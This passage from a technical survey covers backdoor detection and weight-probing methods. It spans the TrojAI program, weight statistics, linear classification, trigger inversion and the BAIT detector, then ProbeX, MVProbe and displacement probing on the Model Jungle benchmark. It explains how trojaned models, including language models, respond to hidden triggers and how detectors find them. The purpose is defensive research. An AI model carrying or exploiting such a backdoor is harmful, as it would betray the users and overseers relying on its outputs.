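Even so, some of the first learned probes, including those of Kolouri and colleagues, were backdoor detectors. Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, likewise trained queries and a classifier together, on a collection of clean and backdoored models. Neither method needs to find the trigger, as long as the backdoor also changes the model's responses to other inputs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report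 of the US research program TrojAI, states that backdoored models do differ from clean ones on some inputs without the trigger. But a fixed set of queries may miss these differences, and TrojAI settled on two other strategies, analyzing the weights and searching for the trigger.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI program in 2020. The organizers assumed a buyer who receives a finished model and knows little about its training data. Over more than 20 rounds, they built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged from malware detectors with a few small layers to language models with up to nine billion parameters.

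The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the tests, published a labeled training set for each round and withheld a test set. Most rounds also had a holdout set, which could reveal whether a team had adapted its detector to the test set through repeated submissions. Teams submitted complete programs, which NIST ran on machines without internet access so that nobody could inspect the test models by hand. Later rounds had smaller training sets, sometimes only one clean and one poisoned model, because a real buyer would have few examples.

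NIST first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes severely, but found that teams were spending much of their time adjusting their probabilities instead of improving detection. It eventually made AUC (area under the ROC curve) the main score. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

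False alarms were a problem throughout. A poorly trained model misclassifies some inputs even without a trojan, and a good model can still have adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool it. The organizers trained their models to be accurate and fairly robust to adversarial examples, which reduced false alarms but did not eliminate them.

The withheld models proved useful. In the fourth round, three submissions from one team scored very well on the training models but poorly on the test and holdout sets. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets. In the submissions they examined from that round, Reese and colleagues found no sign that teams had adapted to the test set.

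### Looking for traces in the weights

A team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) summarized each layer, or each channel within a layer, with statistics such as averages, extremes and norms, similar to the layer statistics used to predict accuracy. Sometimes the team added the singular values of the weight matrices. It then trained a standard classifier on these summaries to separate clean models from poisoned ones. The classifier's AUC was between 0.95 and 0.99 in five of seven rounds, but only 0.75 on one set of object detectors and 0.72 on models that analyze network traffic. Scoring all the models in a round usually took between 9 and 50 minutes.

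The nonprofit institute SRI built networks that respect permutation symmetry, much as equivariant metanetworks do. On malware detectors for PDF files, its version that took raw weights as input had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for a version that took histograms of weights and eigenvalues. ICSI's statistics reached 0.99 in the same round. The teams differed in more than their treatment of symmetry, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but simple summaries again outperformed a more expressive model. SRI suspects that its design went too far by treating whole layers as interchangeable.

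Both of these methods need a collection of labeled models to learn from. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, avoided this requirement by looking for an outlier within a single model. If a trigger sends inputs of every kind to one target class, the final-layer weights for that class tend to be larger than those for the others. The test averages the weights for each class and computes

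Q = (largest average − second largest) / (largest average − smallest)

Suppose a model has eight classes with averages of −0.03, −0.02, −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.06. Then Q = 0.05/0.09, or about 0.56. For eight classes, a value above 0.468 marks an outlier at 90% confidence, so this model would be suspect.

On image classifiers from an early TrojAI round, a threshold of 0.38 caught 98% of the models with patch triggers and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The results for triggers that apply a filter to the whole image are less clear. At a false-alarm rate of 9%, Fields and colleagues give a miss rate of 2% in their text but 16% in their table. The argument also requires a trigger that works on every class, but TrojAI included triggers that affect only one.

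When ICSI kept the dataset and trigger type fixed, weight analysis detected backdoors less accurately as the models grew. The experiment doesn't distinguish between two possible explanations. One is that a large model has many parameters its task barely needs, so changes to them stand out less. The other is that larger models provide more features, so the detector needs more examples to avoid overfitting.

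### A linear classifier on raw weights

The best evidence for weight analysis comes from a simple method. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether a single weighted sum of a model's parameters could separate clean models from poisoned ones. They trained a separate classifier for each architecture.

Their method first finds the 25 weight tensors (the arrays that hold a model's parameters) that best separate the training models. It then keeps the 1,000 weights in those tensors that are most informative on their own. Many TrojAI models were fine-tuned versions of one public model, so the method can subtract that model's weights and examine only the changes. It also rescales each tensor to a common spread. Logistic regression then assigns a coefficient to each remaining weight.

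The method used the same settings in every round, while competing methods were generally tailored to each one. Its AUC was 0.96, 0.99, 1.00, 0.97 and 0.89 in five of the six rounds on the leaderboard. In the remaining round, another set of object detectors, its AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. The training and test models in that round had different triggers and distributions.

Huster and colleagues had no good explanation for why particular weights are informative. In the round with the 0.99 score, the average norms of clean and poisoned models overlapped too much to distinguish the models on their own, although a poisoned model might be expected to have larger weights because it must react strongly to a small trigger. A more flexible classifier that received the norm of every tensor was right 64% of the time.

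Permutation symmetry matters when models are trained from different random weights, because their neurons don't line up by position. Neurons in fine-tuned copies of one model usually do. For independently trained models, the researchers sorted the values in each tensor. The two-neuron example network has incoming weights (2, −1), and the swapped version has (−1, 2). Both become (−1, 2) after sorting. The half-swapped network has the same sorted values, so sorting discards information about how the neurons are connected, just as layer statistics do.

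Despite this loss, sorting often improved detection. On models from a separate 2022 competition, all trained from random weights, it raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign classifiers. But on fine-tuned TrojAI models, where the neurons already corresponded across models, it lowered the AUC for one architecture from 1.00 to 0.80.

The sorted version also detected backdoors with an unfamiliar trigger. Huster and colleagues trained detectors on clothing classifiers with one of two trigger patterns and tested them on classifiers with the other. The AUC was 0.83 to 1.00 with sorting and 0.45 to 0.63 without it. The detector had therefore learned more than the trace of a single pattern, although the classifiers otherwise came from the same training process.

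The main practical limitation is that the method generally needs about 50 labeled models of the same architecture, some clean and some poisoned. In a language round with nine combinations of task and architecture, there were only about 23 models per combination, and many of the classifiers did poorly. Adding the test models tripled the training data and brought the average AUC on the holdout set to 0.77. Someone who downloads one unfamiliar model would first have to find or train such a collection.

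### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion looks for an input change that would set off a backdoor if there were one. For image classifiers, a simple version starts with a few clean images x and a suspected target class t. It then looks for a pattern p and a mask m, which controls how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, by minimizing

Σₓ ℓ(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ·|m|

Here ℓ is low when the model assigns the altered image to class t, |m| is the size of the mask, and λ sets how strongly the search favors small changes. The analyst repeats the search for each class. If nine classes need a patch covering a third of the image and the tenth needs only 2%, the tenth is suspicious.

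Trigger inversion guides its search with the same kind of gradient that trains learned probes. ProbeGen trains one set of probes for a whole collection of models, while trigger inversion starts a new search for each model, which makes it an adaptive form of input probing. It usually needs the weights as well, because the analyst can't compute gradients through the model without them, but the evidence it produces is the model's response to an input.

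A gradient search can find the trigger only if inputs near it also have some effect. If only the exact trigger had an effect, the gradient around it would be zero and the search wouldn't move. In real models, a slightly altered trigger often still works, which gives the search a larger target.

Completing the search for every class takes a lot of computation. K-Arm, a method from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, repeatedly selects which class to work on next, based on how small each class's patch is and how quickly it is shrinking. Some selections are random, which reduces the risk of dropping the true target class too early. In one poisoned model, the target class's patch stayed larger than many others until the fifth round of optimization, but K-Arm eventually identified the class. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62 to 99% compared with methods that search all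 the classes.

Searching for triggers in text requires another change to the method because words can't be varied gradually. PICCOLO, from the same team, represents an unknown word as probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which gradient descent can adjust. It rarely recovers the exact trigger phrase, so it also checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words. It detected backdoors with an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models.

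Finding a trigger doesn't prove that somebody planted it. Clean models sometimes learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and a small input change can exploit them. TrojAI calls these natural trojans. The Ex-Ray method compares the neurons that a suspected trigger affects with those that normally distinguish the input's original class from the class the trigger switches it to. If the two sets largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural. Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of one existing search method by 17 to 41%.

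Planted and natural backdoors may look alike from the outside, because the difference lies in the history of who trained the model and why. A buyer who only wants a reliable model should care about both, but proving sabotage takes more evidence than a working trigger.

### How the two strategies compare

The AUCs below come from the rounds that have both a trigger-inversion result in TrojAI's final report and a score for ICSI's weight statistics or linear classification.

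| Round and task | Weight statistics | Linear classification | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17, Android malware | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| 18, network traffic | 0.72 | – | 0.71 |

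Round 13 shows the clearest advantage for trigger inversion. It used several datasets and architectures, whereas round 10, where linear classification tied for first, used one dataset and two architectures. A detector that learns from other models can gain more when the models are as similar as those in round 10. The two reinforcement-learning results are weaker evidence because SRI's method for those rounds measured how strongly an agent's outputs depend on each part of its input, which SRI acknowledges isn't explicitly trigger inversion.

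The table leaves out the early rounds. In each of the first nine, trigger inversion's best AUC was between 0.91 and 0.95. In the ninth, which covered a mix of language tasks, it reached 0.92, while SRI's weight analysis reached 0.77.

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when reference models are available, but becomes much less effective on large, complex architectures. They call trigger inversion more powerful but computationally intensive, and arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew. The "arguably" is warranted, because linear classification beat trigger inversion by 0.13 in round 11 and several other scores are nearly equal. Trigger inversion's main advantage was that it kept working when comparable training models were scarce or misleading.

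The choice of test models also affected how the two methods compared. Weight analysis is easier when many models are fine-tuned from one source, because a detector can look for unusual changes from the original. Models trained from scratch have no such reference point, and Reese and colleagues found that trigger inversion did better on them. Both settings are realistic, since buyers encounter both kinds of model.

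Adapting detectors of both types from images to language took substantial work. The accuracy of many detectors was robust to changes in architecture or source dataset but extremely sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate, and to the kind of trigger. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining one team's detectors. It improved results on the test models, but the gains on the holdout models varied.

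### Perfect scores on language models

The final report describes large language models as an unsolved security problem. It calls traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for these models, because the possible inputs are so numerous and a trigger can be an idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Yet four teams had a perfect AUC in the first language-model round.

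The winning method, BAIT, searched for the hidden response instead of the trigger. It appended each token in the vocabulary to ordinary prompts as the start of a response. If the model then continued with the same sequence almost regardless of the prompt, BAIT flagged the model. This requires output probabilities but no gradients, so the team could also test BAIT on three closed models through OpenAI's API. Across 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted search methods.

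A perfect score in that round is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there were only 12 test models, which give at most 36 pairs of one clean and one poisoned model. The organizers also found that the backdoors were easy to detect because they produced fixed responses word for word. In later work, the organizers used less predictable responses.

The organizers also ran the four detectors with perfect scores on models whose backdoors worked less reliably. Their results varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly chance. The high scores in the language-model round evidently depended on strong, consistent backdoors. In a similar test on smaller question-answering models, however, the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05.

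Weight analysis had the more basic problem of too few training models. The two language-model detection rounds provided 12 and 11, while linear classification generally needs about 50. The final report's chapter on weight analysis gives no scores for either round.

The activations of these models carry a clear signal when a backdoor is active. One experiment fitted linear classifiers to the activations at each layer, using prompts with and without known triggers. At the best layer, the classifiers detected active backdoors with an average AUC of 0.935, and for almost all the backdoors, detection stopped improving after about the fourth layer. However, fitting the classifiers required examples of the trigger, which someone checking an unfamiliar model lacks.

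One of the TrojAI teams proposed using weight analysis to screen large numbers of models and trigger inversion to check the suspicious ones. This would save computation and produce a concrete trigger as evidence, whereas weight analysis alone gives only a probability. But it would miss any poisoned model that passes the weight analysis.

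## Cost, and what happens on large models

Weight analysis can screen large numbers of models for backdoors or other properties only if each check takes little computation. On small networks, querying takes much less computation than reading the weights with a graph metanetwork. Kahana and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations each method needs for a batch of 64 target models, with 128 probes for both.

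| Target models | Neural Graphs | ProbeGen | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST INRs | 63.40 billion | 0.02 billion | about 3,000 |
| CIFAR10-GS | 94.56 billion | 3.41 billion | 28 |

Running an MNIST INR on one probe takes 1,120 multiplications, one for each weight, so running 64 INRs on 128 probes each takes only about 9 million. Neural Graphs stores a list of numbers for every neuron and connection and processes these lists again in each of its layers. ProbeGen's computational advantage is smaller for the image classifiers because a convolution uses each weight at many positions, while a graph with one node per channel doesn't repeat the work for each position.

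### Why large models are hard for both

A graph metanetwork needs memory for every connection. One 768 × 768 weight matrix from a vision transformer becomes 589,824 edges. If each edge carries 64 numbers of four bytes, one round of message passing produces 151 megabytes of edge features. Training has to keep these values to compute gradients, so four rounds and a batch of 64 models would take about 39 gigabytes for just one of the model's dozens of matrices. The transformer version of Neural Graphs also compares pairs of neurons, so the resources it needs grow with the square of the number of neurons.

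*Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* reports an attempt to run Neural Graphs on large image classifiers. Even with a single layer as input, the researchers had to shrink the metanetwork to fit it on a 24-gigabyte graphics processor (GPU), and its predictions were close to random. The failure of a shrunken version is weak evidence against graph metanetworks in general, and Kalogeropoulos and colleagues got good results from one on ResNet-18 models with 11 million parameters.

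Input probing takes a lot of memory and compute on large models because of how it learns the probes. ProbeGen trains on 32 target models at a time. If each has 100 million parameters, the weights alone take 12.8 gigabytes, and computing gradients also requires storing every model's hidden values for every probe. Kahana and colleagues compare the resources needed to those for training such a model. They name CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion as models that would need a different solution on a limited budget. Using finished probes takes far fewer resources, since it only requires running the target model forward.

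### Multiplying a single weight matrix

*Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* proposes a compromise called ProbeX. It takes one weight matrix X from one layer, multiplies it by learned vectors u₁, …, u_k, and classifies the products:

e = Σᵢ Mᵢ · ReLU(RᵀXuᵢ),  ŷ = Te

The matrix R shortens every product to 128 numbers. Each vector has its own small matrix Mᵢ, and T turns the sum e into predictions. Training adjusts R, the matrices Mᵢ, T and the vectors together. ProbeX classifies XU, where U is the matrix whose columns are the vectors.

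The paper calls this probing because each uᵢ resembles an input to the layer. But ProbeX never runs the target model. It ignores the layer's bias and activation function, and the earlier layers might never produce anything like uᵢ. The method, more precisely called single-layer matrix probing, requires access to the weights and is a form of weight reading.

The paper's proof supports that classification. Without the ReLU, and with enough vectors, ProbeX can represent exactly the same predictors as a linear classifier that reads every entry of X. Its practical benefit is that it needs fewer coefficients. For a 768 × 768 matrix and 100 yes-or-no labels, the linear classifier has 768 × 768 × 100 coefficients, or about 59 million. ProbeX with 128 vectors has 2.3 million, most of them in the small matrices Mᵢ.

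Unlike output-only probing, ProbeX depends on the order of the neurons. Swapping two of the layer's input neurons swaps two columns of X but leaves uᵢ unchanged, so their product changes. The method therefore needs target models whose neurons are already in the same order.

### Why one layer can be enough

Models in the same Model Tree usually meet that condition. A Model Tree is a set of models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, directly or through intermediate versions. Llama 3 and all its fine-tuned descendants form one tree. DINO and MAE, two vision transformers with the same architecture, belong to different trees because their developers pretrained them separately.

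As with TrojAI's fine-tuned models, the shared starting weights keep the neurons lined up across models. Differences between two models also come from fine-tuning rather than from random starting values. Fine-tuning usually changes many layers at once, so a single matrix can contain usable information about the new training data.

The researchers compared two groups of 500 small image classifiers to test the effect of a shared starting point. Each classifier learned 25 classes from a pool of 50, and a linear classifier predicted from the weights which 25 they were. In one group, every model started from the same network, which had been trained for a single pass over images from 25 other classes. In the other, every model started from its own random weights. Accuracy was 84.4% in the first group and 50.2% in the second, which is no better than guessing. The researchers suggest that one pass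 of shared pretraining may be enough to remove the unwanted variation. But the models in the first group also shared their original random weights, so the pretraining may not have mattered.

Adding training models from other trees made the predictions worse. Accuracy was 84.4% with 350 models from the same tree as the test models. It fell to 75.2% with 350 more from a second tree and to 68.6% with a third tree added, then rose to 72.4% with a fourth. ProbeX therefore trains a separate predictor for each tree, so a newly released pretrained model needs its own predictor and labeled descendants.

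This is less restrictive than it sounds, because a few trees are very large. Among roughly 250,000 models on Hugging Face, the 20 largest trees contained half the models, and the 196 trees with at least 100 members contained over 70%. These figures cover only models whose uploaders named the model they started from. Undocumented models, which most need this kind of analysis, may be distributed differently.

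The same paper introduced Model Jungle, a test collection of 14,000 fine-tuned models. It includes one tree of ResNet-101 models and three of vision transformers, each with 1,000 image classifiers. Every classifier learned 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small color photographs. The task is to predict whether a classifier learned each of the 100 classes, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

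### What XU leaves out

Heo, Seo and Yoo (2026), in *What Linear Probes Miss*, proved that XU can be the same for two different weight matrices. If U has fewer independent columns than X has columns, there are changes D to the matrix for which DU = 0. Every row of D is then at right angles to every learned vector (it lies in the null space of Uᵀ), and

(X + D)U = XU

In a 2 × 2 example with one learned vector, u = (1, 1), let X₁ have the rows (3, 1) and (2, 0), and let X₂ have the rows (1, 3) and (2, 0). Multiplying either matrix by u adds up each row and gives (4, 2), so a classifier given only that product cannot tell the two matrices apart, however well it is trained.

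Heo and colleagues propose MVProbe, which adds three products, each with its own learned vectors. XᵀV combines the rows of X instead of the columns. The other two use XXᵀ, which measures how similar the incoming weights of each pair of output neurons are, and XᵀX, which does the same for the outgoing weights of the input neurons. All three can separate the matrices in the example.

| Product | Learned vector | X₁ | X₂ |
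|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | (1, 1) | (4, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Xᵀv | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| XXᵀw | (1, 0) | (10, 6) | (10, 2) |
| XᵀXz | (1, 1) | (16, 4) | (8, 12) |

Doubling X doubles the first two products and quadruples the others, so the larger ones could outweigh the rest. MVProbe therefore rescales each product to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before combining them.

The extra products add little running time if the multiplications are done in the right order. For a 1,024 × 256 matrix X and 128 vectors stored as the columns of W, computing XXᵀ first takes about 400 million multiplications. Computing XᵀW first and then multiplying by X gives the same answer with 67 million. Heo and colleagues count 537 million operations for MVProbe and 97 million for ProbeX, but a pass over the training data took 1.38 seconds with MVProbe and 1.28 with ProbeX, because a GPU does much of this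 work in parallel. On larger matrices from Stable Diffusion, however, MVProbe needed about twice as much memory as ProbeX and up to 50% more time.

### Subtracting the shared starting point

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, kept MVProbe's design and changed its input. The weight matrix of a fine-tuned model is

X = X₀ + Δ

where X₀ is the pretrained matrix and Δ the change from fine-tuning. Every model in a tree has the same X₀, so only Δ can tell them apart. Displacement probing multiplies Δ by the learned vectors instead of X. For the other two products, it replaces XXᵀ with XXᵀ − X₀X₀ᵀ, and XᵀX with XᵀX − X₀ᵀX₀.

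Subtracting the same matrix X₀ from every model adds no information and changes XU by the same amount for all of them. One likely reason the subtraction still helps is the rescaling step. Suppose X₀ contributes (0, 100, 200) to a product, and fine-tuning adds (1, 0, 0) in one model and (0, 0, 1) in another. The products are (1, 100, 200) and (0, 100, 201), and rescaling turns both into about (−1.22, 0.00, 1.23). Subtracting X₀ before rescaling gives (1.41, −0.71, −0.71) for the first model and (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41) for the second.

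A refined version learns the matrix to subtract. It starts from the average of the training models in the tree, so it doesn't need the pretrained model.

### Scores on Model Jungle

The table gives the percentage of correct yes-or-no answers. Heo and colleagues ran ProbeGen and ProbeX themselves for their comparison, and Shin and colleagues reran MVProbe for theirs.

| Method | ResNet-101 | Supervised ViT | MAE | DINO |
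|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on one full matrix | 71.3 | 66.3 | 66.6 | 61.4 |
| ProbeGen, run for the MVProbe comparison | 78.27 | 78.48 | 70.68 | 61.26 |
| ProbeX, original scores | 84.2 | 88.5 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| ProbeX, rerun for the MVProbe comparison | 81.61 | 88.08 | 77.11 | 72.54 |
| ProbeX with four times as many vectors | 87.16 | 90.33 | 77.26 | 73.25 |
| MVProbe, original scores | 92.24 | 92.33 | 81.62 | 78.29 |
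| MVProbe, rerun for the displacement comparison | 91.09 | 92.41 | 81.24 | 77.88 |
| Subtracting a random matrix | 91.19 | 92.28 | 82.46 | 76.82 |
| Subtracting the pretrained matrix | 96.82 | 95.93 | 83.84 | 77.89 |
| Refined displacement probing | 97.33 | 96.51 | 85.24 | 79.11 |

The random matrix is a control, scaled to the same overall size as the pretrained one. On ResNet-101, subtracting it changed accuracy by only 0.1 points, while subtracting the pretrained matrix raised accuracy by 5.7 points, so the choice of matrix matters. On DINO, however, subtracting the pretrained matrix didn't help either, and only the refined version improved on MVProbe.

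Adding a learned offset to the products could in principle have the same effect as subtracting a matrix from the weights. When Shin and colleagues tried an offset that started at zero, it reached 91.11% on ResNet-101, almost the same as MVProbe. The refined version also did badly when it started from a random matrix, reaching 89.33%. The benefit seems to depend on starting training near the shared weights, since the predictor didn't learn the right correction on its own.

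Part of the lead on ResNet-101 comes from the choice of layer. Each method used the layer where it did best on validation models, which was layer 98 for displacement probing and layer 55 for MVProbe. In a separate experiment with both at layer 55, the refined version scored 96.51% and MVProbe 91.73%, so most of the gap remains.

The null-space proof only partly explains MVProbe's gains. The ResNet-101 matrix X has 256 columns, and ProbeX with four times as many vectors as usual uses 512. These learned vectors almost certainly cover all 256 dimensions, in which case XU determines X completely. Yet this version of ProbeX scored 87.16%, and MVProbe scored 92.24%. When Heo and colleagues tested MVProbe with only the product XU, it reached 90.42%, 8.8 points above ordinary ProbeX. Most of the improvement on ResNet-101 must therefore come from other changes, such as the rescaling and the training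 settings. On the three vision transformers, MVProbe with only XU gained just 1.0 to 1.6 points over ProbeX, and the additional products contributed another 3.2 to 4.1.

ProbeGen's 78.27% appears to come from an adaptation that applies its generated vectors to one matrix, since Heo and colleagues describe the benchmark as classification from a single layer. The figure is therefore probably not a score for input probing. Shin and colleagues left ProbeGen out because it passes its probes through the entire model and doesn't apply to a single layer. None of the three papers reports a score for running the Model Jungle classifiers on chosen inputs. Photographs of the 100 classes would be an obvious choice, since a classifier should respond differently to classes it has learned. The benchmark compares ways of reading one matrix, so it doesn't show whether querying these models would work better.

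### Costs outside the training run

ProbeX takes under ten minutes to train on one layer with a small GPU. The best layer differs between trees, even between MAE and the supervised vision transformer, which have the same architecture, so the researchers trained on each layer in turn to find it. ResNet-101 has 105 layers, so a full search at ten minutes each would take 17.5 hours. A poor choice of layer matters less with MVProbe, which beat ProbeX on 311 of the 327 layers that Heo and colleagues tested across the four trees.

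Displacement probing is more efficient still because it needs fewer vectors. To match MVProbe with 128 vectors per product, it needed 6 on ResNet-101, 24 on the supervised vision transformer, 32 on MAE and 96 on DINO. Displacement probing also helps trees share a predictor. Sharing one encoder, the step that combines the products, across four trees reduced the total from 139 million parameters to 39 million. Average accuracy dropped by 1.4 points, compared with 2.8 points when the methods used raw weights.

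All of this requires knowing which tree a model belongs to. Shin and colleagues mixed 2,988 vision transformers from the three trees and grouped them by the distances between their weights, which put every model in the correct tree. Accuracy fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points when 5% of the training models in each tree came from a different tree, and by 3.6 to 5.3 points when 10% did.

### Stable Diffusion adapters

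The rest of Model Jungle consists of 10,000 LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion. A LoRA adapter keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. Each adapter was trained on 5 to 10 photographs to draw one kind of object. Half the adapters cover 200 classes, with 25 adapters per class, and the other half cover 1,000 classes, with five per class.

For this task, X is the product BA. The predictor matches X to CLIP's representation of a class name, so it can recognize classes that were missing from its training data. The scores below, from Heo and colleagues, are the percentages of adapters matched to the right class.

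| Collection | Classes tested | ProbeX | MVProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 classes | Seen in training | 98.48 | 99.80 |
| 200 classes | New | 94.01 | 95.53 |
| 1,000 classes | Seen in training | 35.75 | 97.88 |
| 1,000 classes | New | 52.42 | 97.96 |

ProbeX does well on the smaller set of classes but drops to 35.75% on the larger one, where MVProbe still scores 97.88%. The original paper reported a similar 29.6% for ProbeX. Both ProbeX scores are far above the roughly 0.1% expected from guessing. ProbeX probably does better on the new classes because it chooses among only 150, compared with the 850 seen in training.

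The products based on XXᵀ and XᵀX account for much of the difference, at least on the layers where ProbeX fails. On one such layer in the 1,000-class collection, ProbeX scored 9.4%, using XU and XᵀV together scored 9.8%, and using all four products scored 89.4%.

Heo and colleagues also measured how well each product separates pairs of adapters for the same class from pairs for different classes. On that layer, products with XXᵀ separated them almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.995), while products with XᵀX were no better than chance (0.507). The way people usually train adapters offers an explanation, though the researchers didn't test it. Training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so A may stay mostly random and B may hold most of what the adapter learned. In

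XXᵀ = B(AAᵀ)Bᵀ

the random part largely cancels, because long random rows are nearly at right angles to one another and AAᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. In XᵀX = AᵀBᵀBA, the random matrix stays on the outside. If this is right, ProbeX struggles here mainly because of irrelevant variation between adapters, which is harder to learn to ignore from five examples than from 25.

Subtracting the pretrained matrix makes no difference for adapters, because an adapter's matrix product BA is already the change from the original weights. In the runs by Shin and colleagues, learning a matrix to subtract still raised accuracy slightly, from 98.00% to 99.04% on the seen classes of the larger collection.

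### Training on narrow networks and reading wide ones

Single-layer matrix probing reduces the compute needed for weight reading by ignoring most of the weights. In *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*, Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026) read all the weights, but they train the metanetwork only on narrow networks and then apply it to much wider ones. Producing many narrow networks takes little compute, whereas large trained models are rare.

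An ordinary graph metanetwork accepts networks of any width, but nothing in its design makes its predictions consistent across widths. The two-neuron network from the earlier examples shows the problem:

y = 3·max(0, 2x + 1) + 5·max(0, −x + 4) − 2

Copying both hidden neurons and halving their outgoing weights gives a network with four hidden neurons that computes the same function. Its outgoing weights are 1.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5. A metanetwork that adds up features over neurons can give the two versions different predictions because the sums can change. For example, the sum of the hidden biases rises from 5 to 10.

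The first set of changes removes this inconsistency. The metanetwork multiplies each weight by the number of neurons in the layer it comes from, so the outgoing weights become 6 and 10 in both networks. It then averages messages instead of adding them. If each message is the scaled weight times the sending neuron's bias, the output node receives (6·1 + 10·4)/2 = 23 in the narrow network and (6 + 6 + 40 + 40)/4 = 23 in the wide one. The final step also averages over each hidden layer.

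A wider network can divide the weights unevenly. The two copies of the first neuron could have outgoing weights of 1 and 2 instead of 1.5 and 1.5 without changing the function. A metanetwork that first applies a nonlinear function to each weight may respond differently to this version. The second change therefore makes the metanetwork use weights only by multiplying by them, as the target does in its own forward pass, so that only their total effect matters. This makes the metanetwork less flexible, but Ma and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy.

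They tested both sets of changes on INRs for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and on small convolutional classifiers of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The metanetworks trained on networks of the smallest width and then analyzed wider networks that had been trained independently from random weights. On every dataset, the first set improved predictions for wide networks, and the second improved them further.

The best version stayed accurate on networks up to 42 times as wide as those it had trained on, but only if the target networks were trained using the maximal-update parameterization (μP), which specifies how starting weights and learning rates should change with width so that narrow and wide networks learn in similar ways. With PyTorch's standard settings, accuracy declined more as the networks got wider. The theoretical guarantee also requires μP, along with the same optimizer, data and number of training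 steps at every width. Models on a public hub are trained in many different ways, so the guarantee would not cover most collections of them.

The method also handles changes in width but not depth, and the researchers tested it only on small networks. It avoids the compute needed to train a metanetwork on large models, but analyzing a large model still requires processing all its weights. Unlike single-layer matrix probing, it doesn't require the target networks to share a pretrained ancestor.

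The papers on Model Jungle and on transfer across widths report no results for language models, so they don't directly compare weight reading with input probing on such models. TrojAI's tests on language models come closest, but they covered only backdoors. Shin and colleagues consider language models the most promising next step for displacement probing because the fine-tuned versions of these models form enormous trees.

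Computation shouldn't be an obstacle. Multiplying a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by 128 vectors takes about 2.1 billion multiplications, only 28 times as many as for a 768 × 768 matrix from a vision transformer. Labeled models may be harder to get. The predictors for Model Jungle's image classifiers were trained on about 700 models per tree, far more than TrojAI provided in its language-model rounds.
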